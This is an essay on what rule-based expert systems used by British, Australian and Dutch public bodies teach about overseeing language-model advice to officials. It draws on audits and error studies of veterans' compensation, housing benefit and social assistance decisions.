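# What earlier expert systems in government teach about overseeing language model advice

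## Rule-based advice and language model advice: how each works

An expert system is a program that applies coded rules to the facts of a case and gives a conclusion and the rules it used. From the 1980s, public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom used such programs to advise officials on pensions, benefits, compensation and tax, and sometimes to decide cases. They hoped this would make decisions legally correct and consistent across offices. Governments now use language models for some of the same work. A language model is a program that learns probabilities from text and uses them to produce an answer word by word, and nobody codes the law into it as rules.

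An expert system has two parts: a rulebase, which is the set of if-then rules that analysts write from law and policy, and an inference engine, which is a general program that works through those rules. The engine contains no law, so the same engine can run a rulebase on nationality or one on sick pay. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook's *Expert Systems* (1983), a guide for computing managers, described programs meant to capture the judgement and rules of thumb of human specialists. Skilled staff had to extract this knowledge from the specialists at great expense. Builders of legal expert systems had an easier start, because legislatures had already written down most of the rules.

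### One provision of the British Nationality Act

The best-known demonstration came from Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules during July and August 1983, with no expert legal help. The group meant it as an experiment, not as a working system for the Home Office. The full translation came to about 500 rules. About 150 of them, covering how people acquire citizenship, ran on the small computers of the day.

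Each rule has the form "A if B and C and so on": one conclusion, and any number of conditions that must all hold. Section 1(1) of the Act, in its original wording, gave citizenship to anyone born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force whose father or mother was, at the time of the birth, either a British citizen or settled in the country. Slightly simplified, it becomes three rules:

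```
Birth rule
  P becomes a British citizen on date D under section 1(1)
    if P was born in the United Kingdom
    and D is P's date of birth
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
    and P has a qualifying parent on D

Citizen-parent rule
  P has a qualifying parent on D
    if Q is the mother or father of P
    and Q is a British citizen on D

Settled-parent rule
  P has a qualifying parent on D
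    if Q is the mother or father of P
    and Q is settled in the United Kingdom on D
```

The "or" in the statute becomes two separate rules with the same conclusion. If the citizen-parent rule fails, the engine tests the settled-parent rule.

Sergot and colleagues printed a session in which the user wants to know whether Peter, an invented boy, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from the desired conclusion. It finds a rule that ends in that conclusion, then treats each condition of the rule as a new conclusion to establish, and repeats the process. Eventually it reaches a base-level fact, which no rule can supply, such as a date of birth, and prompts the user for it.

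The user types that Peter was born on 3 May 1983 in the United Kingdom and has not died. The program then prompts for the name of Peter's father. The user types "why" instead, and the program prints the chain of rules behind the question: a father is a parent, and a parent who was a British citizen on 3 May 1983 would satisfy the last open condition of the birth rule. The user then enters "William". William was born in 1952, too early for the birth rule to apply to him, but section 11(1) of the Act gave British citizenship to people who already held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right of abode (the right to live in the country). The user confirms that William met both conditions and that Peter has never renounced or lost citizenship. The program reports that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

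At this point the user can type "how". The program prints the rule that produced the conclusion and the conditions it found satisfied, and the user can query each condition in the same way until only typed answers remain. This record of rules and facts is called the trace. Some of the typed answers settle questions of law rather than plain fact. For example, whether William had the right of abode on 31 December 1982 depends on an earlier statute, the Immigration Act 1971, and Sergot and colleagues suggested that a human expert, or a second rulebase, might have to answer it. The trace shows that somebody typed "yes" to this question, but not whether that answer was right.

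The translation also required more than copying out the statute. Section 1(2) treats newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom as meeting the conditions of section 1(1) unless somebody shows the contrary. Prolog, the programming language the group used, takes "not X" to be true if every attempt to prove X fails. If nobody knows who the infant's parents are, a carelessly coded program cannot prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so it treats the infant as having none and refuses citizenship, the reverse of what Parliament enacted. The group avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only after the user had identified both parents. They called the result less than satisfactory but good enough for most practical purposes.

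Later sections of the Act also required changes to rules already written. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, which affects who counts in law as the father. Sergot and colleagues therefore had to replace "parent of" with "parent of, on a given date" and change every rule that mentioned parents. They wrote that once the rulebase had grown to hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy to make was "largely a matter of luck".

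Two other features of the Act were hard to code because they require judgement. The first is open-textured terms, legal phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" whose application to new facts is not settled in advance. The group took the simplest course and had the program assume that the term applied and add it to the answer as a proviso, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The second is discretion, a power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. For example, one clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special cases. The group wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State so decides. In both cases, the program only marks where a person must make the judgement.

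### Why governments wanted them

As early as 1983, Chang and colleagues listed tax guidance and advice based on regulations among the suitable uses for expert systems, but they were cautious about the technology. They judged that only one of the 41 expert systems they listed, from all fields, had made a genuine commercial impact. They also warned that keeping a large body of rules up to date would be as hard as building it.

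The programs were appealing because the offices they were meant to help applied complicated rules and made many mistakes. In *Computerized Administrative Decision Making and Fundamental Rights*, Fremont (1994) described claimants and their lawyers struggling with complex statutes, diverse case law and unofficial directives, which changed so often that it could be hard to tell which provision had applied at the time. Fremont cited a Canadian commission of inquiry that estimated mistaken unemployment insurance payments at $120 million in 1986. The commission attributed 20 per cent of that to clerical mistakes and 15 per cent to wrong decisions by agents, so a program that corrected every agent's decision would have saved only about $18 million. Fremont suspected, though, that the scale of error was much larger from the claimants' side, since most people never challenge a wrong decision.

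*A web-based Revolution in Australian Public Administration* (Dayal and Johnson, 2000) gives the fullest statement of the case for rule-based advice. Surend Dayal and Peter Johnson had a commercial interest in it, since both worked for SoftLaw, an Australian company that supplied rulebase software to government, and Johnson was its founding director. They described front-line staff who apply frequently changing legislation largely from memory and under time pressure. Agencies cope by giving each officer a narrow slice of the rules and by issuing manuals. They seldom audit whether decisions are right, and instead infer quality from the number of appeals, which Dayal and Johnson called hopeful at best. Drawing on file audits by their clients, the two estimated that an agency was doing well if only 25 per cent of its first decisions were wrong. They named no agency and gave no sample sizes,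 so the figure is best read as an informed vendor's impression. They could also point to a success, the Australian veterans' compensation system, which was the best known of the early deployments.

They also argued that applying legislation takes two skills, and this distinction is more useful than the error rate. One skill is coping with logical intricacy, such as provisions that refer to other provisions, exceptions to exceptions, and definitions that change the meaning of a section forty pages away. Ministers and staff who complain that the law is complex almost always mean this. The other skill is judgement, which means deciding whether a short phrase fits the facts, such as whether a houseboat is a house or whether someone took reasonable steps. They concluded that logical intricacy "can be reliably automated" but that judgements cannot.

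From this Dayal and Johnson concluded that a person who does not know a set of rules can still apply them accurately. The program handles the logic while the user makes the judgements, helped by on-screen explanations, examples and summaries of past cases. They compared the change to the arrival of calculators and spreadsheets, which people once said would destroy skills and now trust without a thought. The argument depends on their view, for which they offered no evidence, that judging whether a phrase fits is "a general human skill" that an officer can exercise well without a working knowledge of the surrounding law.

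Fremont was more ambitious, suggesting that an ideal system could in theory replace unemployment insurance agents, even in deciding whether a claimant had left a job "voluntarily". This was a hope, as none of the three Canadian legal expert systems Fremont knew of had ever gone into commercial or administrative use.

### The dispute over whether law can be coded

Some lawyers and computer scientists thought legal expert systems rested on a mistake about law. Philip Leith, who moved from computer science to a law school in the 1980s, attacked the Imperial College group in print in 1986 and returned to the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). On this view, law has no settled meaning that an analyst could extract and code. Its meaning comes out of argument between opposing sides and shifts with the court and the way the parties present the facts, whereas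 a rulebase stays the same. Leith ridiculed the idea of two litigants presenting a judge with conflicting printouts. Barristers whom he and a colleague interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules, and one said that success in almost every case depended on the judge.

*Legal interpretation in expert systems* makes a related complaint about translating statutes into code. It calls the tempting one-to-one match between statutory provisions and formal rules illusory, because the words of a statute can have several meanings and a single coded term keeps only one.

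*Legal Theory and Legal KBS* (Bench-Capon, 1994) summed up the legal theorist Robert Moles's position as "Law is not rules". Moles argued that judges weigh the consequences of a decision and may rightly depart from what everyone had taken the rule to be, so any program that applies rules without further judgement will misrepresent the law.

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who had worked at Britain's Department of Health and Social Security, replied by writing Moles's own view as a program. Suppose a judge may award a benefit to anyone who seems deserving. The rulebase then has one substantive rule, which awards the benefit if the judge responsible for the claim finds the claimant deserving. Adding the conditions that the claimant be over 65 and live in the United Kingdom makes it look much like an ordinary benefit, with some firm conditions and some room for judgement. Bench-Capon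 added that, strictly, every condition should take the form "the judge accepts that the claimant is over 65", because even a condition that looks plain takes effect only when the person with legal authority accepts that it is met. A rule in a program only allows the machine to draw an inference, so the official keeps whatever discretion the law gives.

This is a good answer, but it works only if users understand that each "yes" they type stands for a separate legal decision, which an adjudicator has to make and a claimant's adviser can only predict. Bench-Capon conceded that Moles's criticism might be fair against the original nationality program, and against any simple system that people use naively. People who are not officials may also use the program. As COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* points out, only courts and tribunals can settle what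 a vague term means, and a user's reading may differ from theirs.

The reply also does not address inconsistency between adjudicators, one of the problems that rulebases were supposed to solve. Bench-Capon gave the example of a former British benefit for married women who were too ill both for paid work and for "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". The drafters chose "substantial" to give adjudicators discretion. The adjudicators then differed so widely that a tribunal had to lay down a definitive reading, which turned out more generous than ministers had intended, and Parliament amended the law. A rulebase for that benefit would have presented every adjudicator with the same question in the same words, and their answers would have varied just as widely.

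Leith's objection applies to some decisions more than others. The barristers' evidence concerns cases that people thought worth fighting over. A benefits office decides thousands of claims in which nobody disputes the claimant's age or address, and deciding these consists mostly of the deduction from rules that Leith disparaged. Supporters of logic programming came to make roughly this distinction. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) reserves programs with a single fixed interpretation for tasks such as routine administration, and recommends programs that hold several conflicting interpretations where the law is vague or the user is a citizen seeking advice. Leith also claimed that legal expert systems never succeeded in use, drawing on medical programs that doctors ignored and a sentencing program for magistrates that never got beyond demonstration. That claim is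 hard to reconcile with the Australian agencies that Dayal and Johnson named as committed to the technology, among them the tax office and Centrelink, the agency that pays social security.

### Advising an official and replacing one

Bench-Capon's reply assumes that an adjudicator decides the claim, no matter who operates the system. Whether one does depends on how an agency sets the system up, and the same rulebase can be used either way. In decision support, the system advises and an official decides. An officer who runs Peter's case reads the conclusion and the trace, and can reject them. In full automation, the program's conclusion takes effect without an official's decision, and a letter or payment goes out. With no officer to answer the open-textured questions, the claimant answers them on a form, or a programmer has replaced them in advance with a fixed test that a computer can run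 on stored data.

A product's label is a poor guide to which arrangement an agency has. Leith recalled that by 2000 most people in the field had dropped the term "legal expert system" for the more modest "decision support system". Dayal and Johnson used the newer term for software with an easy interface, reference material at each question, automatic letters and a link to the agency's records. They wanted members of the public to run the software themselves and have it determine their entitlement at the end of the interview. They said that in many cases officials would need to do no more than check the evidence.

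### The same question put to a language model

A department that wants a language model to answer from the department's own documents usually adds retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model. The software first cuts the legislation and guidance into short passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. An official then types a question in ordinary prose, such as "Peter was born in the United Kingdom in May 1983 and his father William was born there in 1952, so was Peter a British citizen in January 1984?" The software converts the question into numbers too, and picks the few passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Ideally, these include section 1(1) for Peter and section 11(1) for William.

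The model receives a single text containing the department's standing instructions (to answer only from the supplied passages and cite them), the passages and the question. It calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software selects one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many models write out their working in the same way before they write the answer.

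The language model gives the official a paragraph of fluent prose. It might state that Peter was a citizen by birth because William was a citizen at the time, with a link to section 1(1). It might add that William's status depended on the right of abode and request that detail, or it might take the point for granted. Unless the department has connected the model to a separate program that applies the conditions of section 1(1) as coded rules, no such rules are applied. The model generates its stated reasons word by word, as it does its conclusion, and if the official types "how", it generates more text. Running the same question again may produce different wording, and occasionally a different answer.

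## The Australian veterans' compensation system, 1992 onwards

Dayal and Johnson could point to the success of the Compensation Claims Processing System (CCPS). Their company, SoftLaw, began building it for Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs in 1992, to help officers decide whether a veteran's illness, injury or death resulted from service in the armed forces. *CCPS*, a 1994 conference paper by Burgess, Cremen, Johnson and a fourth colleague, gives the most detailed description of the system. All four worked for SoftLaw, and they presented the paper before the department had finished installing the system. Federal auditors, who had no stake in the product, examined the compensation programme in 1992 and returned to it several times over the next decade.

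### Nine stages and six offices

Before CCPS, a claim went through at least nine stages. Each officer handled a single stage, and nobody was responsible for the whole claim. The department aimed to decide claims within 180 days but missed that target for most of them, and a veteran who appealed commonly waited up to three years for a final answer. The federal audit quoted by Burgess and colleagues, *Efficiency audit, Department of Veterans' Affairs* (Worthy, Greenslade and Roberts, 1992), blamed the number of stages, the dead time between them and weak central guidance. The auditors also thought the department had graded some posts too highly.

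The six processing offices also accepted claims at different rates, ranging from 55 to 68 per cent for disability claims and from 42 to 63 per cent for claims about a death. Neither demography nor geography explained the differences. Programme figures for March 1991 showed that claimants appealed against more than 30 per cent of decisions and that about 40 per cent of those were then changed, or roughly 12 in every 100 decisions overall. This is not an error rate, because veterans' organisations readily admitted advising claimants to hold evidence back for the appeal, so the first officer may often have been right on the evidence available.

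A survey of 500 claims suggested that rules could help. Seventeen medical conditions accounted for 60 per cent of the claims, and in almost 90 per cent the claimant attributed a condition to a smoking habit that began in the forces. Officers had nonetheless been treating each claim as if it were the first of its kind.

### The Statements of Principle

SoftLaw had less to code in the statute than Sergot and colleagues had in the British Nationality Act, because the tests for connecting a condition with service used open-textured terms. For veterans who had served overseas, the statute required a "reasonable hypothesis" connecting the condition with war service. For those who had served only in Australia, the decision-maker had to be "reasonably satisfied" of the connection.

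The department therefore had to write the missing rules first. For each of 130 commonly claimed conditions it drew up a Statement of Principle, which listed the circumstances in which it would accept that service had caused the condition. The Statement for hepatitis B, for example, included captivity as a prisoner of war of the Japanese, a poorly screened blood transfusion and a poorly screened organ transplant. Slightly simplified, the transplant route becomes two rules:

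```
Transplant rule
  V's hepatitis B is accepted on the basis of an organ transplant
    if V has had an organ transplant
    and the transplant came before the onset of the hepatitis B
    and the transplant was for an identifiable illness or injury
    and V has established the service link for that illness or injury

Service-link rule
  V has established the service link for that illness or injury
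    if the organ was not adequately screened for hepatitis B
    and the illness or injury is causally related to operational service
```

The first three conditions of the transplant rule are base-level facts, which the officer takes from the veteran's answers or medical records. The fourth is the conclusion of the service-link rule, which needs two more answers. Deciding whether a hospital screened an organ "adequately" takes some judgement. The last condition is harder because it repeats the claim's central question for a different illness.

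SoftLaw used the term "propagation" for cases where service causes one condition and that condition causes another. Under the Statement for pancreatitis, an officer accepted the condition if gallstones had caused it and service had caused the gallstones. Under the Statement for gallstones, the officer accepted them if cirrhosis of the liver had caused them and service had caused the cirrhosis. To reject a pancreatitis claim, the officer had to rule out both links. For some conditions, the officer might in theory have had to investigate more than seven others. Some links did not name the other condition. For instance, corticosteroid drugs can cause high blood pressure, so the officer had to find out which illness the drugs were for and whether service had caused it.

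The law also made it harder to reject a claim than to accept one. The department had to investigate every reasonable route to acceptance, including routes the veteran had never raised. An officer could accept a claim if one route succeeded but could reject it only after all of them had failed. CCPS enforced this by mapping the routes and blocking a rejection while any remained open. Officers could try the most promising route first, and the program gathered unresolved questions into a questionnaire for the veteran's doctor. This design kept an unexamined fact from being treated as false, which could happen in a carelessly coded nationality program. An officer could still close a route by recording that the veteran had never had the linked condition, and the program could not check that answer.

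Before CCPS was ready, the department sent the Statements to its offices as documents and told officers to follow them. The differences between the offices' acceptance rates grew. Burgess and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of the chains, which officers had rarely considered before. Perhaps some offices followed the links and others did not, so the more detailed policy gave them more ways to differ. On that reading, officers needed a program that took them through every route, as well as clear written policy, to reach consistent decisions. However, the supplier gave no figures or dates, and the offices may have adopted the documents at different speeds. If the result is sound, the same problem could arise with any tool that only finds the right guidance and leaves the officer to work through it, including a language model with retrieval.

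### What the supplier claimed and what the auditors found

Burgess and colleagues reported that one officer could now handle a claim from start to finish, and that in more than 90 per cent of claims officers no longer needed to consult the department's doctors. The target time for a decision had fallen from 180 days to 28, but the only speed observed was in Queensland, where officers had finished some cases within three days of the system's arrival. Staff savings of more than A$3 million a year were forecast for after full deployment.

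The department also wanted to spend less on decision-makers, and its stated objectives for CCPS included fewer staff, less use of doctors and a lower grade for the officers who decided claims. In 1999 Dayal and Johnson reported that this had happened, with staff "operating at lower delegation levels than before". The rulebase held medical knowledge that departmental doctors had once supplied case by case. Burgess and colleagues did not measure whether the officers who used it came to know less.

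The best independent evidence is the Australian National Audit Office's *Review of Veterans’ Appeals Against Disability Compensation Entitlement Decisions* (2001). The average time to decide a claim fell from 157 days in 1991–92 to 102 in 1995–96, the first full year of CCPS, and then to around 70 by 2000. By then the target was 75 days, so the improvement was real but well short of 28 days. The auditors also compared costs, in constant dollars, and warned that the earlier figures were estimates:

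| | 1991–92 | 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 39,267 | 54,526 |
| Cost of first decisions | $39.0m | $29.0m |
| Cost per first decision | $993 | about $530 |
| Cost of reviews and appeals | $32.0m | $32.6m |
| Reviews and appeals as a share of total cost | 45% | 53% |

First decisions became much cheaper, but reviews and appeals cost about as much as before. CCPS was about a year late and cost more than $7 million to develop, roughly double the earlier estimates. In 1996–97, auditors tentatively concluded that the department was saving $3 million a year, but they lacked the data on offsetting costs to be sure.

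The suppliers' later figures are less reliable. Dayal and Johnson wrote that the department processed 60 per cent more claims with 30 per cent fewer staff, and that productivity rose by 80 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because that change in claims and staff would raise productivity by about 129 per cent. The department's own estimate, which the Audit Office reported, was almost 30 per cent more decisions with about 30 per cent fewer staff, a productivity gain of a little over 80 per cent.

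The 1996–97 audit found a substantial improvement in consistency, with some acceptance rates converging between states, and urged the department to explore the remaining differences. An independent review in 1997 by a lawyer, Dennis Pearce, and an epidemiologist, D'Arcy Holman, found consistency hard to measure but reported evidence of less variation between states. Neither result isolates the effect of the rulebase, because the department changed its policy, software and division of labour at nearly the same time.

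### Appeals, errors and the record of evidence

Appeals to the Veterans' Review Board, an independent body, fell by almost 20 per cent as a share of decided claims between 1993–94 and 1999–2000. CCPS can account for only part of this fall. From 1995 the department used its power to reconsider decisions under appeal much more widely, and the share of appeals that veterans withdrew almost doubled. In a 2003 follow-up, the Australian National Audit Office reported that every 100 claims decided in 2001–02 led to 17 appeals to the board, which accepted 30 per cent of them, and 3 to a higher tribunal, which accepted 60 per cent. That is about 7 successful appeals per 100 claims, compared with about 12 changed decisions per 100 in 1991, though the 2001–02 figure excludes decisions that the department corrected itself.

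Claimants also still had a reason to save evidence for later, because legal aid and up to $2,500 for expenses such as medical examinations became available only at the higher tribunal. A rulebase cannot apply its rules to evidence that the claimant has not yet obtained.

The department's own checks measured errors more directly. Each month, quality officers in each state re-examined a sample of decisions and counted critical errors, those that could affect the outcome. The department aimed for a critical error rate below 5 per cent over a year and met that target in 1999–2000. This is far below the 25 per cent that Dayal and Johnson thought good for an agency. But the department was checking its own work. It had also developed the checks alongside CCPS, so they did not cover the old system. Most states sampled only about 23 cases a month, so a single error moved a state's monthly rate by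 more than four percentage points, and some managers doubted that the sample was large enough.

One appeal that the Audit Office described shows how much the rules left to human judgement. A widow claimed that her husband, a merchant seaman, had begun drinking heavily because of dangerous wartime voyages and had died of cirrhosis as a result. The Statement for cirrhosis included a threshold of at least 150 kilograms of alcohol within ten years, and the board thought he might have reached it. However, most of his service was on British ships, which did not count. Only two periods of about two and a half months each qualified, both in Australian coastal waters, and the widow said he was still a controlled drinker when she met him afterwards. The board accepted that his time at sea had made him a heavy drinker but could not connect the drinking to those five months, so it refused the pension.

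A program could have compared his drinking with the threshold but could not have decided what caused it. The auditors noted that, even with CCPS, officers needed medical training and the experience to interpret evidence that was often illegible, contradictory or fifty years old. This seriously qualifies Dayal and Johnson's view that such judgements need only a general human skill.

The auditors also found a gap in the record of decisions. Dayal and Johnson had promised that decision support would automatically keep a complete audit trail. Yet when a veteran appealed, a fairly junior officer had to assemble the evidence behind the original decision, often guessing which documents the first officer had used. A record of the answers an officer typed does not show which document, such as a hospital letter, supported each answer. In one four-week period, the board's staff spent more time checking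 the assembled documents for missing or illegible pages than processing them. The Audit Office recommended that officers identify the evidence they had considered whenever they refused a claim, and by 2003 it found that the department's records of evidence had improved.

### Keeping the rules current

Burgess and colleagues expected the Statements to remain "extremely volatile", because legislation, court decisions and medical research would keep changing them. CCPS kept the rules separate from the software, so the department could send a new rulebase to its offices without reinstalling the program. SoftLaw's tools held the rules in something close to ordinary English, and the department's own specialists, who were not programmers, could read and update them and in some cases check them for gaps. Five of these specialists had worked with SoftLaw's team of seven during development. By 1994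 the department was preparing another 100 Statements. The supplier gave no figures for how long updates took or how often they introduced mistakes.

The Statements, which had begun as departmental policy, became legally binding in the same year. A government-commissioned committee under Peter Baume had recommended the change, and Parliament created the Repatriation Medical Authority, a panel of five medical scientists, to write the Statements. Justine Ward, the authority's principal medical officer, and Ken Donald, its chair, explained the system in *Statements of Principles* (2004). The panel works from published, peer-reviewed research. Its Statements bind the department's officers, the review board and the tribunal, whereas previously a claim could succeed or fail on the opinion of a single doctor.

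The authority applies two standards of proof, so one condition can have two lists of causes. Passive smoking counts as a cause of ischaemic heart disease (blocked coronary arteries) after 1,000 hours in visible smoke under the more generous standard and after 10,000 hours under the stricter one. In 2004 depression counted as a cause only under the more generous standard. Officers no longer had to judge whether such a medical hypothesis was reasonable, because the authority had already listed the accepted causes and set numerical thresholds. This brought the law closer to the form needed for a rulebase, which helps explain why CCPS worked. An agency whose statute keeps its broad standards cannot expect a rulebase to fit its law as well.

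The Statements had to be revised often. By the end of 2003 the authority had issued nearly 1,200 instruments covering 276 conditions. Two for each condition would make 552, so more than half must have amended or replaced earlier ones. By then the Statements covered 93 per cent of claims.

### Later systems and the 2025 Act

The department later built more rulebases with SoftLaw and had more success than the family payments agency, which abandoned its own SoftLaw system, Edge, in 2003. By 1999 one rulebase of about 5,000 rules covered the kinds of service that qualified a veteran to claim, and veterans' groups were testing it online. Another covered the special pension rate for veterans whose disabilities kept them from working. According to Dayal and Johnson, writing its rules exposed disagreements among the department's leading experts about what the policy was.

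The department later moved towards full automation. In 2016 the government introduced a bill to let computer programs make decisions on veterans' claims (Computerworld, *Department of Veterans’ Affairs prepares for computerised decision-making*, 2016). From early 2017 an online portal, MyService, used rules from another supplier, Gov Law Tech. That company's undated page, *Overview and Benefits*, says the service has kept up with more than 320 legal changes and helped process over 30,000 claims, but gives no error rate. The service offers a fast track for 40 conditions, which make up about three quarters of claims.

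Up-to-date rules did not prevent delays. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office found that the department delivered most rehabilitation and compensation services within its time targets but that a minority of claims took far too long. The auditors attributed the slow claims to medical reviews and to files left untouched after the necessary information had arrived. AAP reported that the backlog peaked at 45,000 claims in late 2022 and that the department hired more than 500 extra staff. The audit office's *Portfolio overview* for 2026–27 counted 95,650 claims on hand in February 2026, nearly 30,000 of them with no officer assigned. The average claim covered more than four conditions, up from 2.6, and the department still relied on fragmented and ageing computer systems.

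Those systems now have to handle a much larger legal change than a revised Statement. The *Veterans' Entitlements, Treatment and Support (Simplification and Harmonisation) Act 2025* closed two older Acts to new compensation claims on 1 July 2026, leaving the Military Rehabilitation and Compensation Act 2004 to cover veterans of every period. Having a single Act simplifies part of the coding. In 1999 the department needed a separate rulebase just to tell veterans which of two schemes to use. Other provisions add rules that treat conditions the department accepted under the older Acts as accepted under the 2004 Act, and that govern claims still pending at the changeover. The Audit Office listed decision quality during these changes, and during the replacement of the department's computer systems, among the main risks it would watch. A Senate committee must review how the new law is working,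 starting no earlier than July 2027.

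## Dutch social assistance and housing benefit systems: errors counted case by case

An external Dutch study was stricter than the Australian veterans' department's checks of its own work. Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, examined decisions that public bodies had made with two expert systems. IHS handled housing benefit, mostly with full automation. MR-ABW helped municipal officers decide on social assistance, the benefit for people who cannot meet their basic living costs.

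Marga Groothuis, a legal scholar at Leiden University, assessed each decision by going through its file with a checklist. Dutch administrative law had no special rules for decisions by computer, so she held the program and the official to the same standard, drawn from the benefit statute and the general rules of administrative law. The checklist covered the content of the decision, its wording (above all, whether it stated adequate reasons) and the procedure the agency had followed.

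### A million housing benefit decisions

The Dutch Ministry of Planning developed IHS in the late 1980s, and it went on to produce millions of decisions. The program processed three quarters of the application forms without human involvement. For the rest, it prompted an official for particular data and displayed an interim conclusion after each answer. The program wrote every letter, and no one read the letters before they went into their envelopes.

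Between July 1997 and July 1998 the ministry decided 1,031,000 first applications. Groothuis drew 200 of these at random and found 21 errors, none of them in the content of a decision. The rules for calculating the benefit were complicated but left no room for judgement, so the ministry could turn them into a fixed series of steps that the program followed the same way each time. Dayal and Johnson had claimed that software could reliably handle complicated logic, and this sample supports their claim.

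Groothuis's further claim that the program applies its rules without ever making a mistake is too strong. A program with a wrongly coded rule applies it wrongly every time, and a sample of 200 files can easily miss a fault that affects only a small group of tenants. Checking a file also cannot reveal that a tenant misreported an income.

Sixteen of the 200 letters gave inadequate reasons. Dutch law requires an agency to have grounds for its decision and to state them in the decision. IHS assembled its letters from standard blocks of text for standard situations, not from a trace of the rules it had applied in the case. A few of those blocks left out steps of the reasoning, so the recipient could not follow how the ministry had reached its decision.

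The sums and the letters differed because omissions are easier to notice in a calculation than in text. A programmer who leaves a step out of a calculation is likely to get the wrong amount, and somebody may notice this when testing the program. When the author of a text block leaves out the same step, the amount is still right and the letter still prints. The gap could be found only by reading the letter, and the ministry had nobody to do that.

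Sixteen in 200 is 8 per cent, which would mean about 82,000 inadequate letters in the year, though with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 50,000 to 130,000. But the fault was easy to repair, because rewriting a few blocks would have corrected every later letter that used them.

The other five errors were procedural. In three cases, the program failed to check data that the law required the ministry to verify. In the other two, officials made typing mistakes that did not change the amount. So the program accounted for 19 of the 21 errors.

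### Thirty social assistance files

Social assistance law combines fixed rules with rules that require judgement. The General Assistance Act, as enacted in Staatsblad's *Algemene bijstandswet* (1995), set the basic monthly amount at 904.12 guilders for a single person of 21 or over and 1,808.23 for a married couple. A program can look up these amounts. But deciding whether two unmarried people counted as a couple took judgement, because the Act treated them as one if they lived in the same home and showed that they cared for each other, by sharing the household costs or in some other way. The Act also required municipalities to fit the assistance to each person's circumstances, abilities and means.

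A Dutch software company developed MR-ABW for this law in the 1990s, and about a fifth of municipalities came to use it. Its database held the Act, local regulations, case law and general administrative law. The program prompted the officer for facts such as the applicant's date of birth and income, and displayed an interim conclusion after each answer. At the end it drafted an advisory report and a decision letter and passed both to a word processor, where the officer could edit them or print them unchanged.

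Groothuis studied one municipality and drew a random sample of 30 from the 1,145 first applications it decided in 1999. The 30 files contained 25 errors. Groothuis went through each one with the manager of the municipality's social security department, who agreed that they were errors. Groothuis and Svensson (2000) first published this part of the research in *Expert system support and juridical quality*.

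The table sorts the errors from both studies by type and by how far the system supported the task in question.

| System and level of support | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IHS, 200 decisions** | | | | |
| Full support | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Partial support | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 0 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| **MR-ABW, 30 decisions** | | | | |
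| Full support | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial support | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| No support | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| All tasks | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

Only one social assistance error occurred in a task that MR-ABW fully supported. Municipalities could disregard part of the earnings of parents with a child under five, which gave those parents a higher benefit. One applicant qualified for this allowance but did not get it, probably because the officer answered one of the program's questions incorrectly.

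Eleven errors were in the reasons given for decisions. As in the housing letters, the draft gave only some of the grounds or left important steps out of a calculation. Here an officer could have corrected the text before it went out, but in these cases none did, so having an official in the process did not protect the claimant from this defect.

Eight errors came from tasks where the program offered no help and officers had to rely on their own knowledge. Five of the eight were breaches of procedure.

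### The sanctions

The other five errors on partly supported tasks all concerned cuts to a claimant's benefit as a sanction. The 1995 Act obliged a municipality to pay less if, for example, a claimant had not cooperated enough in finding or keeping work, but it did not fix the amount. The municipality had to base the size and length of the cut on the seriousness of the conduct, the claimant's circumstances and the degree of blame.

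If a claimant misses a job interview because a child is in hospital, the officer must first decide whether this counts as a failure to cooperate. If it does, the officer must weigh how serious one missed interview is, how far the claimant is to blame and what a cut would do to the family before setting the amount. MR-ABW supplied a draft text imposing the sanction but did not help the officer weigh these factors. In five of the files, the officer had used the program and had left out this weighing.

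Bench-Capon had argued that a rulebase leaves an official with whatever discretion the law gives. That was formally true in this municipality, since nothing in the program prevented an officer from weighing the circumstances or changing the draft. But the program produced a finished-looking letter whether or not anyone had exercised that discretion. MR-ABW could have held back the sanction letter, as the Australian CCPS held back rejections, until the officer had entered something about seriousness, circumstances and blame. This would at least have prompted the officer to consider those points, although an officer in a hurry could still have typed a stock phrase.

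Groothuis concludes that officers may rely too much on an expert system and stop using their own knowledge where they need it. The sanction files are consistent with this conclusion but do not prove it. Perhaps the officers had never known about the duty or had no time for it, and would have neglected it without the program too. Some may have considered the circumstances without recording it, which would still have been a fault because the decision had to state its grounds. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need comparable files from officers working without the program, or experiments that deliberately give officers wrong advice.

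### How much weight the counts can bear

The figures count errors, not wrong decisions. One social assistance file could contain several errors, so the 25 errors may be spread over most of the 30 decisions or concentrated in far fewer. An error also does not always mean a wrong payment. A claimant whose letter omitted half the calculation may have received the right amount, and an officer who had weighed the circumstances properly might have imposed the same sanction. At most eight of the 30 decisions contained an error of content.

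Thirty files from one town is also a small sample. If the five sanction errors came from five separate decisions, they affected one decision in six, but the true share in that municipality could have been between about 6 and 35 per cent. One or two officers could account for many of the errors. The sample also doesn't show how far the result holds for the other municipalities that used MR-ABW.

Interpreting the contrast between one error on fully supported tasks and 24 on the rest requires knowing how many tasks of each kind the officers performed. A single error would be an excellent record if the program fully supported nine tenths of the work, but less impressive if it fully supported only a few steps.

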